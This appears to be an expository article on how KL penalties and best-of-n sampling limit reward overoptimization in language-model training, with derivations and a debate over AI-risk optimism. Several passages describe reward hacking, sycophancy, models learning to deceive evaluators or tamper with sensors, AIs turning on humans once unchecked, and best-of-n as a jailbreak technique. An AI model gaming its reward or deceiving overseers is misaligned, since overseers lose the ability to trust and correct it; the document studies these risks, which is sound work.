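# KL penalties and best-of-n sampling as limits on how far language models are optimized away from their base distribution

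## The worry about extreme optima and the claim that training never reaches them

KL penalties and best-of-n sampling both improve a language model's outputs against a score while keeping its behaviour close to that of the original model. A KL penalty is a term in the training objective that penalizes divergence from the original model. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws several outputs, say sixteen, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. Both methods matter to AI safety because the scores are imperfect, and optimizing for them without limit could produce outputs that score very high but are useless or harmful. One argument for optimism about AI risk is that the two methods stop practical training well short of that point. Critics reply that the methods guarantee less than they seem to, and that newer kinds of training don't use them.

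### How developers tune a language model with a reward

A language model is a neural network that learns, in pretraining on a very large body of writing, to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Drawing tokens from these probabilities one after another produces text. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy before further training is the *base policy*. It imitates its data, including the rude and mistaken parts, so a developer who wants a helpful assistant has to shift the probabilities.

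Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, so developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give replies numerical scores that fit these choices. In the usual set-up, if one reply scores higher than another by d, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), so a gap of zero means an even chance and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Once the reward model fits the data well enough, reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

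The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the developer wants. A *gold reward* is a score that does represent that aim. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users.

### Why the top score can go to a worthless output

A reward model learns only from human comparisons of replies. These replies usually come from the base policy or a closely related model, so most are fluent and on topic. The comparisons constrain the scores of similar replies fairly well. The model also scores outputs unlike any in the comparisons, but those scores are extrapolations that no human choice has corrected.

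Optimization selects for the highest scores, and an output can score very high either because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it. The more unusual outputs a search covers, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model hugely overrates. The reward model's error would hardly matter for a strange output picked at random, since it could go either way and nobody would see the output.

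In Lambert's example of the crude kind, policies repeat rare tokens because some quirk in the reward model's training made those tokens raise the score. A milder kind is a long, confident-sounding reply that scores well but is no more helpful than a short one. Lambert separates both from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones of the same task. Here the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward is a flawed measure of quality. Past some point, gold reward falls as proxy reward rises, a stage called *overoptimization*.

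The *extreme optimum* is the output with the highest proxy reward, however unlikely it is under the base policy. Unconstrained reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward this output, because expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring output or divided among outputs that tie for the top. The quality of such a policy depends entirely on whether the proxy reward is accurate for those outputs.

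In an old example from the literature on AI risk, a machine's builders tell it to cause smiles because they assume that smiles indicate happiness. A powerful enough machine would cover the world with tiny smiling faces, which would satisfy the measure better than any number of contented people could.

A chatbot that answers every question with a rare token repeated forty times is a much less serious failure, and any user would notice it. But it has the same structure, and the worry is about what the top-scoring output would be for a more capable system with more ways to act.

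### Measuring distance from the base policy

To say that training stays "close" to the base policy, one needs a measure of closeness. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For each output, take the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes it than the base policy did; then average over outputs, weighting each by its probability under the new policy:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(x) · ln( new(x) / base(x) )

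Suppose a prompt allows only two replies, one candid and one flattering. The base policy gives the flattering reply 10% of the time and the candid one 90% of the time. After training, the policy gives each reply half the time. Flattery is now five times as likely, and ln 5 is about 1.61. Candour is 0.56 times as likely, and ln 0.56 is about −0.59. The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of these logarithms under the new policy, 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.5 × (−0.59), or about 0.51.

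The unit is the *nat* because the logarithms are natural. Logarithms to base 2 would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Very roughly, a divergence of one nat means that a typical output of the new policy is e (2.72) times more likely than it was before. Researchers often speak of KL "distance", though the measure is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the example changes the result to 0.37.

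Training the example policy further, until it always flatters, would bring the divergence to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. When a policy always produces the same output, its divergence from the base policy is the natural logarithm of one over that output's base probability, so it is small for common outputs and large for rare ones. If the base policy gives each token in a string of fifty unrelated rare tokens a 1 in 100,000 chance when its turn comes, a policy that always produced this string would have a divergence of about 576 nats. Lambert reports that researchers follow the divergence closely during training, and that a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model.

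### The optimistic argument

With these terms the argument fits into four steps.

1. Reward models are reliable near the base policy: among outputs that the base policy often produces, a high score usually marks a good output.
2. Practical training stays near the base policy, because developers use KL penalties, choose among a modest number of samples, or stop training early.
3. So practical training does not reach extreme optima, and what it does reach is mostly good.
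4. Future training will resemble present training in this respect, so future systems will not reach extreme optima either.

Staying near the base policy is enough to keep training from settling on fifty rare tokens, but we can conclude that the resulting policy is good only if the reward model is also right about ordinary outputs. Moving slowly helps somewhat, because developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model before its scores for those outputs become unreliable. After many such rounds, though, the policy may be far from where it began, and the safety of the result then depends more on the new comparisons than on any limit on how far the policy moves.

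The strong version of the conclusion is that the limits make extreme optima unreachable, and the weak version is that they have made extreme optima unlikely in systems trained so far. The strong claim is literally false for ordinary language models, because they give every string of tokens some probability above zero and a cap on an average still allows rare exceptions. A defender therefore has to mean that extreme optima are too rare to matter, and has to explain how rare that is and how much harm one instance could do. The weak claim needs much less support because it only summarizes experience with the kinds of training that developers have used.

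Few writers defend all four steps in this form, but parts of the case appear in several places. Korbak (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justifies the penalty as part of approximating a target distribution that the developer defines in advance. This claim is about the goal of penalized training, and the target distribution is only as good as the reward used to define it.

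Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, come closer to the premise that practical training stays near the base policy. They want to use language models as predictors, and they note that a reward may make sense only "up to a point". Past that point, maximizing a human judge's confidence could mean attacking the judge, so some limit on KL divergence seems important to them. They doubt that the limit has to be an explicit penalty. Stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold has much the same effect, and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, already restrains the size of each step. If they are right, training can stay near the base policy without a penalty term, as long as something else limits the total divergence.

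Belrose and Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) is the best source for the wider optimism. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) quotes them as putting the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The reasons that Byrnes and other critics quote from the essay are that developers can run many repeatable experiments on an AI system; that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, would dismantle the circuitry behind a secret murder plot and reuse it for something better; and that human values are simple enough for children to learn within a few years. None of the quoted passages mentions KL penalties or best-of-n sampling, so they don't show that Belrose and Pope make the argument from limits, though it is compatible with what they do argue.

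### The reply

One objection to the premise that reward models are reliable near the base policy is that a policy can do harm without moving far from it. In the worked example, a policy that always flattered had a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base policy. Lambert describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When one user said they felt like a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. The reply was the kind of fluent English that a model trained on human writing could easily produce before any tuning. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive. An error of that kind affects outputs close to the base policy, where the argument assumes the reward model is reliable.

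In a comment under Byrnes's post, Marks makes the general point that starting from a helpful model will not prevent a bad result if the reward systematically favours looking good to evaluators over being good. The policy may learn to slip in subtle errors that evaluators miss or to tamper with the sensors they rely on. Marks allows one exception, early stopping, but asks for a stronger case that the model will be robustly aligned by the time its developers stop, before it has learned to deceive them. This is a fair demand, because anyone relying on a distance limit needs a reason to think the policy will be good where the limit stops it.

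Critics of the premise that practical training stays near the base policy can say that developers are loosening or dropping the limits. Even for ordinary RLHF, a commenter on the text by Hubinger and colleagues had the "vague understanding" that the penalties in use were much weaker than Korbak's reading requires, though this is only a hint. Lambert observes a larger change, which is that post-training now includes rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct. A developer who trusts the check has less reason to keep the model close to the base policy, since closeness to web text was never the goal. Someone who expects feedback to stay flawed on hard questions will still want the limits.

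Long tasks weaken the same premise even where a penalty remains. The KL divergence over a whole attempt is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A policy that diverges from the base policy by 0.01 nats per token, which would be hard to notice in any one sentence, accumulates 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. A chatbot reply is seldom that long, but a software agent's work on one task can be.

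Byrnes disputes the premise that future training will resemble present training. He argues that if the most powerful future systems learn in a substantially different way, evidence from current language models does not carry over to them. The alternative he has in mind is a brain-like design that plans with a model of the world and keeps learning while it works. If future training is basically the same as today's, he finds many of the optimistic claims "pretty plausible", and many pessimistic ones as well. The argument from limits is more fragile than that dispute suggests, because its premise can fail even if the architecture stays the same. Training a language model for longer, with a different reward and no KL penalty, already removes a limit on how far it is optimized away from its base distribution.

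Belrose, in her own reply under the same post, denies that the essay's arguments depend on future AI being anything like a language model. She says they hold as long as developers align the system with "white-box" optimization, which adjusts its internal parameters directly. Even if she is right, this does not support the argument from limits, because gradient descent on a reward is white-box optimization and also moves a policy away from its base.

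Belrose and Pope also expect continuity because each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next. Greenblatt, another commenter there, accepts this if each generation can secure fairly strong alignment in its successor, but he does not think weaker control is enough. In his counterexample, every AI smarter than humans behaves well until it gets work that humans can hardly check, and then turns on them.

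*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* was written by a pessimist who expected systems below a certain level of capability to be easy to shape with rewards, and who worries about systems above it. If optimists and pessimists both predicted the good record so far, it supports the weak claim but does little to settle the fourth step. Marks suggests that systems might become harder to shape suddenly, because training can favour tricking the overseer only once the pretrained model can do it well. A more capable base policy may also make a clever deception as likely as gibberish was under an older one. The same KL budget would then allow more harm.

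## Best-of-n sampling: how far choosing among samples can go

Best-of-n sampling is the easier of the two methods to analyse, because simple probability limits how far it can move outputs from the base policy's distribution. When a user requests a summary with n = 16, the base policy independently generates sixteen summaries, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Sampling and selection together define a new policy, since they give every possible output some probability of reaching the user.

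### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n sampling can return an output only if it appears among the n draws. If the output has probability p under the base policy, the chance that at least one of the n draws produces it is at most n × p. Best-of-n sampling therefore never makes an output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. This bound holds for every rule that picks one of the n draws, so it doesn't depend on the reward model being accurate.

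*BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024), derives the exact probability that best-of-n sampling returns a given output. It is the output's base probability multiplied by two factors. The first is the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher, raised to the power n − 1. This factor is at most 1 and is tiny for mediocre outputs. The second lies between 1 and n, and is close to n when the output is too rare to be drawn twice. A rare output with the top score therefore gets nearly the full n-fold increase, so the bound is nearly tight in the case that matters most.

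If the reward model hugely overrates an output with a base probability of one in a billion, best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 still produces that output with a probability of at most one in a million. This limit applies to each prompt separately, so a service that answers a billion such prompts would expect to produce the output up to a thousand times, compared with once under the base model.

The bound gives no protection against common flaws. Suppose that 1% of the base policy's outputs share a flaw, such as flattery, and that the reward model always scores those outputs highest. At n = 1,000 the bound is 1,000 × 1%, which exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. Best-of-n selects a flawed output whenever at least one of the thousand samples has the flaw, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. An attacker can exploit the same effect. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note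 in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model, that is, to get it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

### The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n

To find the KL divergence, rank all outputs by score and give each one its percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the base policy is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio by which best-of-n changes the probability of an output at that percentile. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio under the new policy. Since ln u averages −1/n there,

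KL(best-of-n ‖ base) = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation treats percentiles as continuous, which is accurate if no output is likely enough to come up twice among the n draws. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward favours one of them. As n increases, the policy approaches always giving the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without bound.

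The formula's error is usually negligible for long replies. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.0005 nats when n = 16 and δ is one in a million. The error can be large for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Using the formula as a safety limit is cautious, because the true policy is at least as close to the base policy as the formula implies.

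| n | KL divergence, upper bound (nats) | Expected best score, if scores are normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance that a flaw in 1% of samples appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | over 99.99% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | practically 100% |

Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.69 nats of KL divergence, and less when n is small. The score grows even more slowly. If the proxy reward is normally distributed over the base policy's outputs, the best of 1,000 samples scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average in expectation, and sixty times as many samples add only about one more. The computation required rises in proportion to n. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Sampling and scoring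 for 1,000 prompts took them roughly 700 hours on an A100 GPU. The computation needed therefore limits best-of-n well before any mathematical limit does, at least when the developer has to generate and score every sample.

### Quantilizers and the bound on harm

The *quantilizer*, an older proposal from the literature on AI risk, comes with the same kind of guarantee. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this agent, which ranks its options by expected utility and then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, suggests that the base distribution could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. With q = 0.01, the agent acts as that human would in the best 1% of cases, as judged by its utility function.

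A quantilizer makes each option in the top fraction 1/q times as likely and never takes the rest. Now let c(x) be the harm that option x would do, with zero as the minimum. Since no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. MIRI gives the factor as 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. Best-of-n has the same property with n in place of 1/q:

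Σ new(x)·c(x) ≤ n × Σ base(x)·c(x)

This bound is useful because it applies even if nobody specifies c. It covers harms that the designers forgot or never imagined, as long as the base policy rarely causes them.

Among all rules that keep expected harm within this factor for every possible c, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility. Best-of-n achieves slightly less proxy reward. Beirami and colleagues analyse "rewind-and-repeat", a form of quantilizer that draws outputs until one reaches a score threshold. If 1% of base outputs reach it, the procedure needs 100 draws on average, scores higher than a random base output 99.5% of the time, and has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 scores higher in at most 100/101 (99.0%) of such comparisons, with a divergence of at most 3.6 nats. For the same average number of draws, best-of-n therefore scores slightly lower than the threshold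 rule but stays about one nat closer to the base policy.

A standard objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a ruthless maximizer, since that is an excellent way to get a good enough result. Taylor also answered this objection, arguing that a quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is rare in the base distribution.

Safety then depends on the base distribution. The post *when to use quantilization* states the assumption that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward function, but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. This is plausible for a careful human demonstrating a task, but less so for a language model that has learned from the mistakes of millions of people, because a reward model will fail to penalise or even reward some of those mistakes. A thousandfold increase may also be acceptable for a tiny harm but not for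 a small chance of catastrophe. MIRI concedes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and in a long task with selection at every step, these increases multiply.

### Choosing n, and trusting the scores less

Even a modest n can be too large. Suppose that an output's gold reward equals its percentile under the reward model, except that the top 1% of outputs are worthless. The expected gold reward under best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1). It rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.81 at n = 9 or 10, then falls to 0.36 at n = 100, which is worse than not selecting. The KL divergence from the base distribution is about 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 3.6 nats at n = 100, so a KL limit that seems strict could allow either.

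*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the n at which gold reward peaks the "hacking threshold" and derives an equation for it. Solving the equation requires the average gold reward at each percentile of proxy reward. Developers who rely on a proxy usually don't have this information, so in practice they have to estimate the threshold from a sample of trusted judgements.

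*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the best n depends on the reward model's accuracy, measured by ε², its average squared error over outputs of the base policy. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the average squared error over selected outputs is at most n·ε², and the reward model overrates them by at most √n·ε on average. On a reward scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.05, the average overrating is at most 0.2 for best-of-16 and 0.5 for best-of-100. At n = 400 the bound reaches 1, the full width of the scale, so it guarantees nothing. The paper also proves that in bad cases the loss grows at about this rate.

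Drawing too few samples also causes a loss, because they may not include a good output. This loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and is larger when good outputs are rare under the base policy. The best n balances the two losses, but developers seldom know either for a given prompt. Best-of-n makes the problem harder than necessary, because n sets both how widely to search and how far to trust the scores.

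Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, controls these separately. It gives no weight to outputs below a cut-off score, and above the cut-off, weight rises linearly with score at a rate set by a parameter β. The algorithm goes through the draws, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. With β fixed, extra draws only bring the procedure closer to the same target distribution, so the guaranteed quality does not deteriorate as n grows.

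They compared the pessimistic rule with best-of-8,192, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic rule changed it by +0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 did slightly better, at +13.1% against +12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic rule because they chose its best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. The results support the claim that pessimism protects against a bad reward model more than the claim that it improves accuracy in general.

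A simpler remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks among the samples at random but favors higher-scoring ones. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke safety constraints in 10.3%. Choosing among 75 samples with intermediate softness improved these results by about 8 to 9 points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single level of softness was best on both measures for every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the mitigation modest.

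Other researchers change the scores that selection uses. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each output by its lowest rating or by its average rating minus a penalty for how much the ratings varied. An output is then selected only if none of the five models rates it very low. A much larger reward model supplied the gold reward. They saw no overoptimization with either rule up to n = 12,500, and final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimization when the wrong labels were included.

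These are the most encouraging results for any safer selection rule, but reward models trained on the same comparisons can share an error, which comparing their scores would not reveal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. The paper's own method applies pessimism to best-of-n using a single, unchanged reward model.

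Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead retrain the reward model against best-of-n. In each round, they select outputs with the current reward model, then lower their scores relative to outputs from a reference policy, while still requiring the reward model to fit the human comparisons. On a summarization task, this raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning on the same pessimistic scores, without a KL penalty, produced a policy that performed well despite being far from the original distribution. This suggests that better scores can partly replace a limit on distance from that distribution.

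### Repeating the selection after retraining

The limits so far concern one round of selection from a fixed base policy. *Faster WIND* (2024) reports that researchers turned to best-of-n distillation because of the compute needed to draw n samples for every request. The developer fine-tunes the model until a single output has roughly the distribution of the best of n, and can then use the new model as the base policy and select again.

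Two rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-256. If 256 outputs are divided into sixteen groups of sixteen, the best of the sixteen group winners is also the best of all 256. In general, as Sessa and colleagues point out, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round of best-of-n^k if the model imitates the selected distribution perfectly each time.

Five rounds of best-of-16 are therefore equivalent to one best-of-1,048,576, but the developer draws only 80 outputs per prompt instead of a million. Each round still limits how much likelier an output can become to a factor of 16, and the KL divergence to 1.8 nats, relative to the model that round started from. Over all five rounds, the factor rises to over a million and the KL bound to 12.9 nats. An output with a base probability of one in a billion can reach one in a thousand. Assuming normally distributed scores,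 the expected best score rises from 1.8 standard deviations above the mean after one round to about 4.9 after five.

Sessa and colleagues present this compounding as an advantage, because nobody has to fix the final n in advance. In their summarization experiments, reward levelled off for models distilled once from best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, but kept rising with repeated distillation at n of 2 or 4. Their practical algorithm repeatedly distils best-of-2, and twenty perfect rounds would also equal best-of-1,048,576. When they ran it on Gemma 7B, the KL divergence from the original model rose steadily throughout training. The algorithm can include an extra KL penalty, but this penalty is based on distance from a running average of the policy's recent parameters, so it slows the drift without capping the total. Google used the algorithm to tune its released Gemma 1.1 models.

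Real training can fall short of n^k or overshoot it. Eighty draws are unlikely to include a one-in-a-million output, so the model reaches such outputs only if it can build up to them from features of earlier winners. Training can overshoot because the n-fold bound applies only to selection. Gradient descent on the selected outputs generalizes, and may greatly raise the probability of similar outputs that were never drawn. The ideal case is therefore a useful estimate of how fast the limit loosens, but not an upper bound.

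Mixing in original data can restore a limit on how far repeated retraining moves the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses repeated retraining both on selected outputs alone and on a mixture that includes real data or samples from the initial model. A short calculation shows when the mixture helps. Suppose a share s of the training data is best-of-n outputs from the current model, the rest comes from the original base policy, and the model fits the mixture exactly. If s × n is below 1, no output becomes more than (1 − s)/(1 − s·n) times as likely as it was originally, however many rounds follow. For best-of-16 with 5% selected data, the limit is 4.75 times. If half the data is selected instead, s × n is 8, and a rare output with the top score becomes about eight times as likely in each round. Eight rounds would take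 it from one in a billion to nearly 2%.

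## The KL penalty: what it charges for and what it lets through

Best-of-n sampling limits how much likelier any single output can become, whereas a KL penalty limits an average over all outputs. A penalized policy can therefore make one output thousands of times likelier while barely changing the probabilities of most others. Because the penalty is applied during training, its effect also depends partly on how close training gets to the best policy under that penalty.

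### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies, kept a frozen copy as the prior policy, then rewarded the network for following rules of music theory. They reasoned, in part, that hand-written rewards often cannot be fully trusted, so the network should keep most of what it had learned from data.

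*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. In its story-continuation tasks, people judged the style of the text, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons for including the penalty when training models to summarize Reddit posts: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the same method to train InstructGPT, a general assistant. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

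### The objective and its best policy

For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(new) = Σ new(x)·r(x) − β·KL(new ‖ base)

Here r(x) is the proxy reward of output x, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the base policy. At β = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 5 nats scores higher on J than the base policy only if its average proxy reward is more than 0.5 higher.

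This objective has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under one sum:

J(new) = −β · Σ new(x)·ln( new(x) / [base(x)·e^(r(x)/β)] )

The values in square brackets don't sum to 1, so they don't form a policy. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives one:

best(x) = base(x)·e^(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of this policy, J(new) = β·ln Z − β·KL(new ‖ best). Training cannot change β·ln Z. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when the new policy equals best(x).

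The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the base policy with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled, where r is the output's score and β is the penalty coefficient. If one output scores β higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e. Two outputs with the same score keep the ratio they had under the base policy. A strange output that was a million times rarer than a sensible one stays at least a million times rarer unless it scores higher.

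### The best policy as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley point out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output, and the best policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the best policy is exactly the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

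This gives the optimist a good argument, because penalized training aims for the original model updated on some evidence, with its knowledge and habits intact wherever the evidence doesn't bear on them. Korbak thinks a language model shouldn't aim to put all its probability on the top-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. Other methods that fit a target distribution, but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning, get comparable results, so he concludes that RLHF works because it fits a distribution rather than because it maximizes reward.

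The protection is also strong in the example, because if 80% of the base policy's texts are inoffensive, conditioning makes no text more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely. But this depends on β being 1 and on the reward being a well-calibrated log probability. A smaller β raises the classifier's probability to the power 1/β. At β = 0.02, a text rated inoffensive with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, while a text rated at 0.90 gets about 0.005. This amounts to counting the same evidence fifty times, so small errors in the classifier's confidence determine which texts remain likely.

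Coefficients of this size are normal. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarization tasks, and InstructGPT's best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02. Such small values support the earlier commenter's suspicion that practical penalties are too weak for Korbak's reading. The reading still holds formally, because β can be absorbed into the definition of the reward. But the developer then has to justify treating fifty times the log probability as the right evidence, and Korbak concedes that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on choosing β.

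In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the reward while the KL penalty continued to hold the model to natural language. The researchers had told their human labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the reversed reward favoured it, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, so the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

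### How strong the protection is

Suppose a prompt allows three outputs: an ordinary one with reward 0, a good one with reward 1, and an exploit that the reward model wrongly scores at 10. The base policy gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.099999 and 0.000001. The table shows the best policy at four values of β.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.01% | 0.02 |
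| 1 | 75.4% | 22.8% | 1.8% | 0.24 |
| 0.71 | 34% | 16% | 50% | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 13.7 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the exploit's probability from 1.8% to over 99%. No value of β gives the good output a probability above about 24%, because lowering β to boost the good output boosts the exploit even more.

The formula also gives a general cap. Z is an average of e^(r/β) over the base policy's outputs, so it is at least e^(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. An output's probability therefore rises by a factor of at most

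e^(range/β)

where the range is the highest reward minus the lowest. In the example this is about 22,000 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.5. (A slightly tighter version replaces the lowest reward with the average reward under the base policy.) Best-of-n has a cap of n whatever the scores are. The cap under a KL penalty depends on the scores, and it grows exponentially when a reward model overrates something badly.

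An exploit with base probability p gets more than half of the optimized model's probability once its reward exceeds that of every other output by about β·ln(1/p). This margin is 13.8β for a one-in-a-million output and 20.7β for a one-in-a-billion output, so making an exploit a thousand times rarer raises the reward error needed by only 6.9β.

At β = 0.02 the penalty is good at stopping gibberish. The string of fifty rare tokens from the first section, at 576 nats, would need a reward advantage of about 11.5 points to offset the penalty. On the usual scale, that corresponds to odds of roughly 100,000 to 1 that a person would prefer the string, so only an enormous error in the reward model could give it that advantage.

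The same coefficient barely restrains a common flaw. Suppose the base policy flatters 10% of the time and the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher than the candid one, which corresponds to a 52.5% chance that a labeller prefers it. Optimization then multiplies the odds of flattery, originally 1 to 9, by e^5, so the best policy flatters 94% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 over the base policy's outputs. At that scale, the cap excludes almost nothing. An output whose reward is 5 standard deviations above the average could become up to e^50 times as likely at β = 0.1, and e^167 times at β = 0.03. Training does not get that far. In a test with an automatic sentiment score, Ziegler and colleagues compared trained policies with estimates of the best policy at the same KL divergence. They found a significant gap after two million samples, the number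 used in their main experiments, and more training largely closed the gap. Some of the safety of such runs may therefore come from incomplete optimization, and a developer with more compute would lose that protection.

Even if training is incomplete, a policy that does at least as well on J as the base policy has a KL divergence from it of at most the gain in average reward divided by β. At β = 0.02, a gain of one point still allows a divergence of up to 50 nats.

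### The price of making something more frequent

Often the concern is a kind of behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice, and not one particular output. Suppose the base policy behaves this way with probability p, and the new policy does so with probability q. The least KL divergence that this change requires is

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The method with the smallest KL divergence multiplies the probability of every output of that kind by q/p and the probability of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Changing the relative probabilities of outputs within either group increases the divergence.

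Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a billion to one half requires a KL divergence of about 9.7 nats. An increase from one in a million to one in a hundred requires about 0.08 nats, although the behaviour becomes 10,000 times as frequent. Best-of-2 sampling has a divergence of up to 0.19 nats, but it never more than doubles the probability of anything. Two policies with similar KL divergences can therefore give very different guarantees about rare events.

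If training raises the frequency of a behaviour from one in a million replies to 1%, the behaviour becomes 10,000 times as common. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, but the KL average weights it by the new frequency of 1%, so it adds only about 0.09 nats. Departures from the base policy therefore add more to the penalty the more often they occur. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, whose total harm also depends on how often they happen. It is less suitable when one instance could be disastrous, because a service with a million conversations a day would go from about one such reply a day to 10,000.

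Removing a behavior entirely can also require little divergence. If 20% of the base policy's replies express uncertainty, eliminating such replies requires a divergence of only 0.22 nats, by the same formula with q = 0.

### How developers apply the penalty

In practice, developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled replies instead of summing over all possible outputs. The policy writes a reply, and a frozen copy of the base model computes its own probability for each token. The estimate is the policy's log probability minus the base model's, added up over the tokens in the reply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score is applied at the end of the reply and the penalty is applied at each token.

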